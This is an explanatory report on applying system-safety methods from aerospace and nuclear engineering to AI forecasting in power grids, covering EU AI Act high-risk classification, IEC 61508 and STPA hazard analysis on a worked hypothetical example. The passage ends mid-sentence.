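# System safety and product safety for AI in critical infrastructure: methods from aerospace and nuclear engineering

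## Product safety, system safety and learned components

Critical infrastructure means the installations and networks that a society cannot do without for long, such as those that supply its electricity and water. Much of it is also safety-critical, meaning that people can get hurt when it malfunctions. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) lists power grid control, water treatment, aircraft flight control and reactor shutdown among safety-critical systems.

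Two established approaches aim to keep such systems from doing harm. Product safety is the legal approach, in which someone checks an item against set requirements before it goes on sale or into service, and authorities then police the market. System safety is the engineering discipline that identifies and controls hazards across a whole system, including its people and organisations, for as long as the system exists. Grid operators now use models trained on data to help run power grids, but both approaches took shape decades before anyone did this.

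### AI in the control room

Electricity generation and consumption have to match at every moment to keep the grid's frequency steady, which in Europe means 50 hertz. When power plants or consumers depart from their schedules, the transmission system operator, which runs the high-voltage network, has to correct the imbalance with reserves. Britain's system operator, NESO, explains in *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs* that reserves are power the control room buys in advance and keeps on standby.

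The Swiss operator, Swissgrid, uses AI for part of this job. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* describes a tool called the Optimizer that predicts how much balancing power the grid will soon need, picks the cheapest offers and activates them automatically. Swissgrid brought it into live operation between January and May 2025. A human operator oversees it and regularly checks the results. The tool began as a decision aid that staff hardly used, partly because it took so much time, and the company brought in interns to increase its use until the automated version was ready. Steiner is a communications manager at Swissgrid, and the article gives no error rates.

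In the United States, *Dynamic reserve* (2026) describes how the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, which runs the grid across much of the middle of the country, uses machine learning to forecast its uncertainty and sets its reserve requirements accordingly. Utilities also use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, according to Wilden (2026) in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards what an AI system had read and why it acted as it did. According to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and cited a risk in "growing dependency".

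### Where the two traditions came from

Modern European product safety law dates from 1985 and began as a way to remove trade barriers. Member states had their own technical rules, and the Community directives meant to replace them, product by product, had become too numerous and too technical. The Council of the European Communities approved a new division of labour in its *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985* (1985). Directives would set only the essential safety requirements, and standards bodies would write detailed, voluntary specifications. Authorities would presume that products made to the standards met the requirements, while manufacturers who did not follow the standards would have to prove that their products met them. Conforming products could move freely across the Community, but authorities would make spot checks on the market and withdraw dangerous products even if they were certified.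 *Council Resolution 90/C 10/01 of 21 December 1989* added a policy on conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets its requirements. The EU AI Act of 2024 follows the same pattern.

The 1985 text requires that products not endanger people or goods "when properly installed and maintained" and used for their intended purpose. That is a sensible requirement for a kettle manufacturer, but much of what can go wrong with a power grid component depends on how it is installed, maintained and used, which its manufacturer has little control over.

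System safety came out of the American missile programmes of the 1950s. Nancy Leveson, an MIT aeronautics professor, recounts in *An Introduction to System Safety* (2013) that each engineer on the Atlas and Titan missiles was responsible for the reliability of one component or subsystem, and nobody was specifically assigned to make the whole system safe. Problems at the interfaces went unnoticed. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within eighteen months of the fleet becoming operational. The air force had usually blamed accidents on pilots, but it couldn't do so here because the missiles had none. Investigators traced a large share of the losses to design, operations and management. The Minuteman missile then became the first weapon whose contract included a formal system-safety programme, and NASA set up a similar programme after a fire killed three Apollo 1 astronauts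 in 1967.

Under the older approach, called fly-fix-fly, engineers flew an aircraft, found out why it crashed, fixed the cause and flew again. *The History of System Safety* explains that engineers abandoned this approach for nuclear weapons and space travel because those systems had to be safe the first time. In Leveson's account, commercial aviation and nuclear power instead changed their designs slowly and accumulated experience. That method fits learned models poorly, because a company can retrain a model between two shifts, and the old version's good record is then weaker evidence about the new one.

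Leveson also estimates that 70 to 90 per cent of the design decisions that affect safety are made in the earliest stages, when engineers settle the concept, requirements and architecture. A utility that starts looking for hazards only after buying a finished model has missed most of the chances to design them out cheaply.

### Loss, hazard, barrier and risk

A loss is an outcome that those responsible have decided they must prevent, such as deaths or an uncontrolled blackout. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if surrounding conditions are bad enough. In a water network, the loss might be illness among customers and the hazard contaminated water in the mains. Whether anyone then falls ill depends on who drinks the water before a warning arrives, which the waterworks can control far less than the state of its mains. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter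 that applies Leveson's work to AI, Dobbe (2022) argues that this definition is useful because it directs designers to states the system should never enter and leaves them free to find ways of ruling those states out.

A barrier is anything that stops a fault from becoming a loss. A chlorine sensor that closes a valve is one, and so is the technician who reads the sensor.

Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. Nothing has zero risk, so the National Academies treat a system as safe when its risk falls below a level that society tolerates in that setting. Commercial jets achieved a risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022, equivalent to one fatal accident in about 25,000 years of daily flying.

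### Reliability is a different property

A system made of reliable parts can still be unsafe, and Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* treats the opposite assumption as one of the most widespread mistakes in engineering. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. An engineer can establish the reliability of a single valve on a test bench, but the valve's safety depends on what it connects to.

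The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander shows that reliable parts can produce an accident. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded and the movement generated spurious signals, which were expected noise. The software engineers had worked from a requirement that such signals meant touchdown, so the program shut off the descent engines and the lander crashed. The legs and the software both worked as specified, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash. The designers had failed to account for how the two interacted.

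*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) describes the opposite case, an unreliable component in a system that can cope with its errors. Airlines use AI models to predict the weather, and the predictions are sometimes wrong. A wrong prediction may cost money, but crews receive real-time measurements that correct it, and pilots train for sudden changes. Dobbe offers this as an illustration, without accident data. It holds only if the measurements are independent of the forecast and the pilots have time to react. If either condition fails, the same forecast error becomes dangerous.

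Improving one of the two properties can even worsen the other. A stronger tank bursts less often, but it may do more damage when it does, because it bursts at a higher pressure.

Dobbe's 2022 chapter lists this as the first of seven lessons from Leveson's book, worded as "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Most of the other lessons follow from taking the whole system as the unit of analysis. Describing an accident as a chain of events is inadequate because it leads investigators to stop at a broken part or a careless person. After a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a crossing truck in 2016 and killed its driver, American investigators acknowledged human error, but they also found two problems with the car that did not involve a malfunction. Its design had allowed the driver to disengage for long periods, and its automated control system could not identify a truck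 in that position and had never been meant to.

Dobbe also argues that operators' errors come from their working environment, that reliable software can be unsafe, and that organisations drift towards higher risk, especially under cost pressure, unless someone watches for the drift. The chapter's final point is that blame discourages people from reporting what they know. Dobbe concedes that it would be naive to expect these methods to carry over to AI without difficulty. The AI cases in the chapter concern cars, policing and welfare fraud, so the case for applying the methods to AI in a power grid rests more on argument than on demonstration.

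The remaining lesson is that probabilities may be a poor way to understand and communicate risk. Nuclear engineers, who calculate how often accidents should happen, disagree. Leveson argues that if the Mars Polar Lander team had known the fatal scenario well enough to put it into a risk calculation, they would have known enough to change the software instead. That is persuasive for design errors, since an engineer can remove them once they are found, but much less so for forecast errors. Because nobody can remove forecast errors, the operator has to decide how much protection to hold against them, and that depends on how often they happen and how big they get.

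### What a learned component is

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. In supervised learning, the most common method, developers collect past cases in which both the input and the right answer are known. For a model that forecasts grid imbalance, the inputs might be weather forecasts, the time of day and the last few imbalances, and the answer is the imbalance that followed. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs are close to the recorded answers. The model then produces an output for any new input. *Probabilistic forecasting of power system imbalance* (Van Gompel et al., 2024) presents a forecaster of this kind built with deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The work is relevant to the Belgian operator Elia.

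No line in such a model specifies what it should forecast on a windy Sunday during a cold spell. The developers specified a goal, roughly "be close to the record on average", and training produced the individual behaviours. This makes the reliability term "failure" hard to apply. *Engineering a Safer World* defines a component failure as not meeting requirements, so a component without requirements cannot fail. A badly wrong forecast on that Sunday may therefore violate no written requirement. This gap is inherent in how learned components are built, but ordinary software has gaps in its requirements too. Leveson, whom Dobbe quotes on this, traces nearly all serious software accidents of the preceding twenty years to flawed requirements rather than coding errors.

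Errors also grow when conditions differ from the training data. The National Academies note that the usual way of arguing for safety depends on the system operating in environments similar to those its designers considered. Engineers can specify the range of conditions the component is meant to work in, called its operational design domain. But the model still produces a number outside that range, and that number looks no different from one produced inside it.

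*Analysis of the French system imbalance* (2025) reports that forecasters can predict the French imbalance adequately a few hours ahead. It also reports that the imbalance itself is hard to predict a day ahead, but that the extreme values that determine how much reserve to buy can be predicted accurately enough. A model can therefore learn something about rare, large errors from data, but the data cannot show how it will perform on a kind of day they do not contain.

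### The grid example

The numbers from here on come from one hypothetical case, whose assumptions are all invented. A transmission operator uses a learned component to forecast the imbalance on its grid every 15 minutes, or 4 × 24 × 365 = 35,040 times a year. The operator sets its reserves from the forecast, and a person in the control room supervises.

The grid has enough slack to absorb a bad forecast in 99% of the intervals. The other 1%, about 350 intervals a year, are stressed. In a stressed interval, the power shortfall could turn out much bigger than the model predicted. Such a large under-forecast could lead to uncontrolled load shedding, where customers lose power in places and amounts that nobody chose. This load shedding is the loss, and the hazard is a grid with too little reserve for the coming shortfall. The supervising operator is the first barrier.

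The set-up is close to real practice. Slides from Fingrid (2024), the Finnish operator, show that every 15 minutes the Nordic operators forecast the imbalance in each zone and request reserves based on the forecast. If the request turns out wrong, faster automatic reserves have to make up the difference. According to the Nordic Operations Development Group's *Nordic Balancing Philosophy* (2025), the risk that these fast reserves will run short rises when the frequency strays more than 0.1 hertz from 50. Generators can run only within a certain frequency band, and outside it their automatic protection may disconnect them. If power is already short, this deepens the shortage, and at worst parts of the region black out.

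An accuracy score can hide failures in the 1% of intervals when the grid is stressed. A model that made large under-forecasts in all of those intervals and no others would avoid such errors 99% of the time, but it would expose the grid to the loss about 350 times a year, nearly once a day. A second model might make large under-forecasts in 3,504 intervals, a tenth of the year, but only when the grid has slack. It would score far worse on any count of errors but, on these assumptions, would never put the grid in danger.

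## What product law checks and where it stops

The AI Act is the European Union product law that applies to the forecaster in the grid example. It entered into force in August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. A utility's obligations under the Act depend mostly on whether its system counts as high-risk, because the Act puts heavy duties on high-risk AI systems and few or none on most others. Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* cites earlier Commission guidance that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act.

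The Act divides its duties between two parties. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. A grid operator that buys a forecasting system is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both provider and deployer.

### The tests in order

The software has to be an AI system, meaning a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A model trained on past imbalances clearly meets this definition.

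The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The first applies when the system is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or is itself such a product, and that law requires a third-party assessment of the product. The second is based on Annex III, a list of uses. Point 2 of that list covers AI systems intended as safety components in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the networks that supply electricity, gas, heating and water. Forecasting software in a control room is not normally part of a regulated product, so Annex III is the relevant list.

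The next test is whether the system is a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments, defines this as a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte points out in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the second half of this definition can cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

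The original Act already contained both halves of the test. The amendment narrowed the first by tying the safety function to the component's intended purpose, which must be to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A new Article 6(1a) also excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of things like performance optimisation, service efficiency and convenience. Under Article 6(1b), however, such a system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The law firm Orrick, in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), describes the new test as narrower, which is mainly true of the first half. Article 6(1b) does not mention property, so an optimisation tool whose failure would damage only transformers may fall outside the Act.

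The provider determines the intended purpose, so it could try to avoid a high-risk classification by how it defines that purpose. The European Commission's draft limits this by having authorities look at everything the provider supplies, including instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help a provider whose marketing promotes the high-risk use. A deployer who gives an ordinary system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then explain the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless it clearly specified that the system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. The provider still makes the initial classification itself, and market surveillance authorities only supervise.

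For critical infrastructure, the draft guidelines also require the system to directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. It can do so by detecting dangerous situations or urgent maintenance needs, by preventing, limiting or mitigating harm, or by supervising another system that performs a safety function. Tools that only inform, support or optimise do not qualify, nor do tools used solely for cybersecurity.

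On the draft's reading, the other condition for a system to fall under point 2 is that its deployer must be a critical entity. Member states designate these organisations under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law on keeping essential services running. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a national transmission operator and unregulated at a small municipal utility. Deployers don't have to tell their suppliers about the designation and can instead require high-risk compliance in their procurement documents, so a supplier might learn from a tender that its product is high-risk.

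The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, two months before the amended definition became law, so the final examples may differ. The consultation was due to end on 23 June but closed on 23 July, and the Florence School of Regulation expected the final text by the end of the year. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was seeking comments on a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, but it did not list any final classification guidelines. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

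### Dates, existing systems and machinery

The amendment postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products under Annex I, it postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The European Union blamed late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The Act keeps the 1985 presumption in favour of those who follow harmonised standards, but most of the high-risk requirements have no such standard yet.

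A system already in service when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The grace period covers every unit of the same type and model, so a supplier who lawfully sold one unit before the rules applied can keep selling identical units without taking on the new duties.

It is hard to say what counts as a change of design for a learned component. An operator might retrain its forecaster every month with the same software and inputs, and the model's behaviour would change each time. The recital that explains the grace period does not mention retraining. If retraining does not count, a forecaster that entered service in 2027 could be a very different model by 2035 and still be exempt.

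The amendment moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, which already included civil aviation. Products in Section A must meet the Act's requirements directly, while for those in Section B the requirements take effect mostly through each sector's own law. The Commission must now write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The move affects a learned safety function built into an industrial machine more than it affects control-room software.

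### The grid example under the tests

The forecaster is an AI system, and the transmission operator is very likely to be a designated critical entity. If the supplier describes the forecaster as a tool for setting reserves economically, it has no safety function on paper, although one could object that reserves exist to keep the grid stable. The remaining question is what happens when the forecaster fails.

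The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, covers almost exactly this case. It describes a human-supervised AI system that forecasts grid imbalances at intervals of, for example, 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead people inside and outside the operator, which can affect grid stability and cause the electricity supply to malfunction. It still does not class the system as high-risk, citing the "lack of a direct link between the system and potential harm".

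Under the draft, the forecaster in the grid example is not high-risk, but that conclusion is open to doubt. Neither the amended definition nor Article 6(1b) contains the word "direct". The idea comes from a recital of the original Act, and recitals explain a law but are not binding. The Commission's forecast also differs somewhat from the one in the grid example, because it supports operational planning, whereas the grid forecast determines how much reserve the operator holds. The comparison would be weaker still if the operator also let the software activate reserves automatically, as Swissgrid does.

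Requiring a direct link also conflicts with how engineers think about hazards, since there is nearly always a gap between a hazard and the loss it can lead to. In the grid example, a low forecast leads to thin reserves, and if a large shortfall follows, the grid sheds load and someone's home ventilator may stop. A lawyer can use the gaps in this chain to argue that the forecast did not directly cause harm, even though safety engineers see the chain as an ordinary description of how a blackout happens.

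The draft's other electricity examples show how fine the line is.

| System in the draft | High-risk? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | None stated |
| Anomaly detection used for later improvements, or checked by an operator | No | Only enriches human decisions |
| Outage warnings sent to the control centre | No | One precaution among several, and a wrong warning causes no outage |
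| Demand forecasts for grid optimisation | No | Core safety functions are separate |
| Supervised imbalance forecasts | No | No direct link to harm |

Anomaly detection is included in one case and excluded in the other. The difference seems to be how the output is used. The included system supports decisions about critical functions, such as whether to shut something down, while the excluded one informs later improvements or flags something for an operator to check. But an operator who uses the software to help decide on a shutdown is also checking what it found, so the same program could be included or excluded depending on how its supplier describes it.

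The reasoning about outage warnings is weaker. A false alarm creates no outage, but operators who rely on the warnings should worry more about one that never arrives. Elsewhere on the page, the European Commission treats a system that detects heavy objects on vulnerable bridges as high-risk because a failure could mean that nobody notices a potential collapse in time. It is hard to see why a missed blackout warning should be treated differently.

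According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), AI systems that jointly influence a decision in a high-risk use are to be classified together as a single "complex" system. If a second model used the forecast to decide which customers to disconnect in an emergency, the two might count as one high-risk system, even if the forecaster alone would not.

A forecaster that is not a safety component falls outside Annex III, so there may be no official record of it. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but their providers must still document their reasoning and register the system. These duties do not appear to apply to the provider of a forecaster outside Annex III.

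### What high-risk status would require

If the final guidelines put the forecaster in the high-risk class, Article 9 would require its provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider would have to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, evaluate them for the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It would also have to test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, and update the analysis with what it learns from systems in the field.

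Article 10 sets quality criteria for training and testing data, which must, among other things, be sufficiently representative. For the forecaster, an assessor might ask how many cold, windless evenings the data contain. Article 11 requires technical documentation, and Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. Under Article 13, the provider must give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy and the circumstances that can reduce it.

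Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. The provider must declare the system's accuracy metrics, but the article does not specify which ones to use. A provider could therefore declare 99% accuracy for a forecaster that fails in every stressed interval, unless the risk analysis has shown that stressed intervals need a separate metric.

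Before sale, the provider must have a quality management system and carry out a conformity assessment, which it does itself for critical infrastructure. Among the uses in Annex III, the European Union's list of codes for outside assessors covers only biometric systems. After sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on plans for this monitoring, with a voluntary template.

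Deployers have a shorter list of duties, mostly in Article 26. They must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and make sure the input data they control are suitable. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they see a serious risk, they must suspend use of the system and tell the provider. Some deployers of high-risk systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, but the Act exempts critical infrastructure from this requirement.

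The Act does not settle who pays when an AI system causes damage. EU product liability law now covers software, but the Florence School of Regulation notes that the law would not cover damage to an electricity network caused by a malfunctioning AI system. The network's owner would have to rely on national law, which differs between member states.

### The Act beside IEC 61508

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems and similar equipment already work to IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems. In *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, Sovrano and Masetti (2022) compared this standard with the Act as the Commission first proposed it. Under the standard, engineers start with a hazard analysis and work out how much a safety function has to reduce the risk. The required reduction places the function in one of four Safety Integrity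 Levels, with stricter design requirements at higher levels. The Act instead classifies a use qualitatively, by whether it is on a list.

The two also differ in what they expect of developers. The standard emphasises modular designs that engineers can test piece by piece, whereas the proposed Act concentrated on the data. Under the standard, an external institution assesses the result, while under the Act, providers enter information in an EU database, part of which is public. Sovrano and Masetti conclude that the Act is centred on transparency and the standard on safety. This slightly understates the safety requirements in Articles 9 and 15 of the final Act, but the two do have different starting points. In the grid example, an engineer applying the standard would ask how often a bad forecast could lead to uncontrolled load shedding and how serious that would be, while a lawyer applying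 the Act would ask what the forecaster is for and how directly it is connected to harm.

IEC 61508 is also hard to apply to learned components. Sovrano and Masetti report that it does not recommend AI at Level 2 or above, because AI can make software harder to understand, predict and test. They treat this as close to a ban. The entry covers only the use of AI to correct faults, but it would still be hard for a neural network to meet the standard's general requirements for predictability. They also expected standards bodies to harmonise IEC 61508 with the Act, or replace it, by 2024. This has not happened, and the only harmonised standard published under the Act so far is on quality management.

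### The argument that product law is insufficient

Dobbe's 2025 paper argues that safety goals can be stated only for a whole system in its setting, and that requirements on the model must be derived from those goals. Product-safety standards concentrate on technical measures. Dobbe concludes that these standards can be part of the answer but "will never be sufficient to enforce comprehensive and meaningful AI safety management practices".

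The paper is mainly about general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots, whose developers cannot foresee most of its uses. A single-purpose forecaster is an easier case, but its supplier still doesn't know how much spare capacity the grid will have next winter, how quickly the automatic reserves respond or how many people work the night shift. The supplier therefore cannot calculate how large an under-forecast the grid could withstand. The operator has this information, but the Act does not oblige it to do the calculation if the forecaster is not high-risk.

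Some dangers also arise from interactions between products that each work as intended. The Commission notes in its example that imbalance forecasts directly influence market players. Suppose traders see a forecast of surplus power and cut their generation. If enough of them do so, the surplus becomes a shortage. The forecaster and the traders' software might each pass an assessment, because the problem is in how they respond to each other.

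Product assessment can also miss the risk created by a shared supplier. Neighbouring operators often count on importing power from each other in an emergency. If they all use the same forecasting model, it may under-forecast for all of them on the same evening, when none has power to spare. An assessment of one forecaster for one intended purpose need not reveal this. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) describes a related gap for general-purpose models. The Act recognises that such a model can pose risks across society, but a system built on the model may escape meaningful oversight unless it falls into a listed high-risk category. A forecaster built on a general-purpose model would be in this position if the draft examples stand.

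Organisational causes are even harder for product law to address. If a utility halves its night shift to save money, the forecaster and its documentation stay the same, but the supervisor who used to question odd forecasts now has twice as many screens to watch. If the forecaster is classed as high-risk, Article 26 at least requires the utility to assign competent people to oversee it. Otherwise, the Act mainly requires the utility to take measures that support its staff's AI literacy.

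Almada and Petit (2025) make a different criticism in *The EU AI Act*. They describe the Act as a hybrid of two traditions in EU law, product safety and the protection of fundamental rights, and argue that combining them can fail if their structural differences are ignored. They attribute the difficulties partly to technology outpacing the law and partly to institutions continuing along familiar paths. This supports Dobbe's point that product law is a poor fit for some of what the Act is meant to do. But the criticism applies less to power grids than to uses such as hiring or policing, because product safety law has always dealt with physical harm. The more serious problem for infrastructure is that the Act examines one product at a time.

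### The replies

The Act already requires much of what system-safety engineers ask for. Article 9 applies throughout a system's life, and Article 72 includes interactions with other AI systems, so the law still applies after the point of sale. However, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information, neither of which would put more people on the night shift. Both articles also apply only to high-risk systems, so under the current draft they do not cover the forecaster.

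Laws other than product law bind the operator directly. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires designated operators to assess, at least every four years, everything that could disrupt their service, and to take measures against it. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires them to manage cybersecurity risks, including those from their suppliers. The EU's 2017 guideline on electricity system operation requires transmission operators to hold enough reserve to cover their imbalances at least 99% of the time, based on historical records. This duty applies to the state of the grid, so an operator can't meet it just by buying a certified forecasting system. National licences may add conditions.

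These laws cover some of what the AI Act leaves out, which weakens the claim that nobody is responsible for the whole system. But they are general laws, and an operator could comply with all of them without examining how its forecaster behaves on the kinds of day missing from its training data. If an operator isn't designated a critical entity, the resilience directive doesn't cover it and, under the draft's condition, point 2 doesn't cover its AI either.

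The last reply is that a broader definition would burden harmless tools. A control room may use dozens of forecasts of demand, wind, sunshine and prices, and nearly all of them can affect grid stability in some way. A class broad enough to include them all would require a lot of paperwork for harmless tools and discourage operators from replacing worse methods. *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), which the European Parliament adopted by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, aims in part to avoid this burden for AI functions that only assist users or optimise performance and whose failure poses no risk to health or safety. According to the Florence School of Regulation, some researchers and industry stakeholders instead think the definition is too narrow, because it may leave out uses such as managing customers' demand.

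The cost argument is a good reason not to classify every forecasting tool as a high-risk product. It is a much weaker objection to requiring the operator to analyse its own control room, because the operator can stop examining a tool once the analysis shows that the tool's errors cannot leave the grid short of reserves.

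## Finding the hazards

A transmission operator analysing its own control room needs an orderly way to find what could go wrong, because engineers who simply make a list will mostly write down things that have gone wrong before. Engineers call this orderly search hazard analysis, and its several methods differ mainly in where the analyst starts.

### Three older methods

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a system's components. The analyst lists the ways each one can fail and works out how each failure would affect the whole system. In the grid example, one row of the analysis table might cover a crashed forecasting server and another a dead frequency meter. *Assessment of Hazard Analysis Methods for Nuclear Power Cyber Security*, by Turner, Wheeler and colleagues, reviews several methods for digital equipment in power plants. It rates FMEA above most other methods for single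 failures, but FMEA does not capture complex interactions or the timing of events. The table also has no obvious row for a server that runs normally but produces a bad forecast.

In fault tree analysis, the analyst writes the loss at the top, identifies what could directly cause it, and joins the causes with AND and OR. Uncontrolled load shedding might need a large under-forecast AND a stressed grid AND a supervisor who misses the error. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way until reaching basic faults. The finished tree shows which combinations of faults are enough to cause the loss. Turner and colleagues cite a fault tree of a plant's circulating water system in which eight different pairs of digital faults could each disable the system, without any human error or hardware failure. Examining one fault at a time would have missed all eight pairs. However, fault trees are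 poorly suited to representing loops, such as a forecast that changes the market, which then changes the imbalance the model was forecasting.

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, uses guide words. A team goes through the process piece by piece and asks what would happen if there were "no", "more", "less" or "late" flow at each point. For the forecast, "less" leads the team to consider a forecast that is too low, which FMEA could easily miss. The weakness of HAZOP is that the team considers one deviation at a time. Turner and colleagues note that it does not analyse the combined effects of several failures, and that in a highly connected system a deviation in one place may have its cause somewhere else.

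All three methods take a system apart and study the pieces or the chains of events between them. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in *STPA Handbook* that this is legitimate only when the parts behave the same alone as they do together, there are no feedback loops, and it is enough to examine interactions in pairs. They describe a Tupolev airliner that landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012. The switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the software that prevents reverse thrust from deploying in mid-air also prevented it from deploying on the runway. The pilots expected it to deploy as usual and applied high engine power, which pushed the aircraft forwards into an embankment. No part had failed, so an analysis of failed parts would have missed the cause. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that HAZOP, fault trees and standard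 risk assessment all rest on assumptions about accident causes that are no longer complete.

### STPA on the grid example

Leveson and Thomas instead propose System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a matter of control. A controller is any person, program or organisation that gives commands and receives feedback. An accident happens when the controllers together fail to keep the system within safe limits. The analysis has four steps.

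In step one, the analyst names the losses and hazards. The transmission operator in the grid example settles on two losses:

- L-1: uncontrolled load shedding
- L-2: damage to generators or grid equipment

It leaves out money wasted on unnecessary reserves and records that choice, as the handbook recommends. It then lists three hazards, each linked to the losses it could cause:

- H-1: The grid has too little reserve for the coming shortfall. [L-1, L-2]
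- H-2: The grid has too little room to absorb the coming surplus. [L-1, L-2]
- H-3: The reserves are behind a congested line and cannot reach the shortage. [L-1]

H-1 is the main hazard in the example. H-2 is listed because a surplus raises the frequency, and generators may disconnect if it rises too far.

Leveson and Thomas insist that a hazard describe the state of the whole system and not mention any component, because naming a component commits the analyst to a cause too early. "The model under-forecasts" is therefore not on the list. A team that listed it as a hazard would spend its time improving the model and might never consider buying more reserve. Cold weather isn't a hazard either, since the operator cannot control it. As a rule of thumb, more than seven to ten hazards means the list is too detailed.

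The analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint. For H-1, the grid must have enough reserve for the coming shortfall. If it doesn't, a second constraint requires the operator to notice and act before the frequency leaves its safe band.

Step two is the control structure, a map of who commands what and what feedback they get. The grid example has six controllers:

- The regulator sets rules on reserves and receives incident reports from the transmission operator.
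- The supplier trains the model, installs new versions and receives records of its errors.
- The model receives weather data and recent imbalances, and sends a forecast to reserve dispatch every 15 minutes.
- Reserve dispatch, an ordinary program, turns the forecast into requests to power plants and batteries, which report back what they can deliver.
- The supervisor watches the forecast, the reserves and the frequency, and can override dispatch.
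- Market participants decide how much to generate and consume. They see prices and the forecast, which the transmission operator publishes.

The control structure includes the market participants because they affect the imbalance and the forecast affects them. A parts list for the forecasting software would not include them.

In step three, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. These are commands that cause a hazard because a controller gives them, withholds them, mistimes them or applies them for the wrong duration. The table shows all four types for two control actions.

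| Type | Reserve request (dispatch) | New model version (supplier) |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Dispatch requests no extra reserve before a large shortfall [H-1] | The supplier leaves the old version in place after several large wind farms join the grid [H-1, H-2] |
| Given | Dispatch requests too little reserve for the coming shortfall [H-1], or requests it from plants behind a congested line [H-3] | The supplier installs a version that is better on average but worse in stressed intervals [H-1] |
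| Mistimed | Dispatch requests reserve too late for slow plants to start [H-1] | The supplier installs a version just before a cold spell, when supervisors do not yet know its typical errors [H-1] |
| Wrong duration | Dispatch keeps batteries discharging after a shortfall has passed, which leaves them empty for the next one [H-1] | The supplier ends a trial run in autumn, before the model has faced winter conditions [H-1] |

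Requesting no extra reserve is the right decision on most nights, so each entry has to state the conditions that make the action dangerous.

### Two loss scenarios

In step four, the analyst asks why a controller would take an unsafe action and writes each answer as a loss scenario. The two scenarios below, which use invented numbers, explain why dispatch might request too little reserve.

In the first, something breaks. At five o'clock on a cold evening, the weather feed freezes and keeps sending the afternoon's wind speeds. The wind has dropped since then, but the model still receives figures for a breezy afternoon and forecasts a shortfall of 200 megawatts. The real shortfall will be 900. Dispatch requests reserve for 200, and the supervisor sees an ordinary number on the screen. Three requirements follow:

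- Dispatch must reject forecasts based on weather data more than 30 minutes old.
- After a rejection, dispatch must request a fixed amount of reserve based on the largest past shortfalls.
- The supervisor's screen must show the age of the data.

Product assessment could miss the other scenario, in which traders react to the published forecast and nothing malfunctions. The model forecasts a surplus of 300 megawatts, which would be correct if nobody saw the forecast. Traders expect a low price and cut their generation by 800 megawatts in total, so the grid ends up 500 megawatts short. Dispatch has prepared for a surplus, so it has requested no reserve against a shortage.

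Testing the model on last year's records would not reveal this problem, because last year's traders were reacting to last year's forecasts. The requirements therefore fall on several parties:

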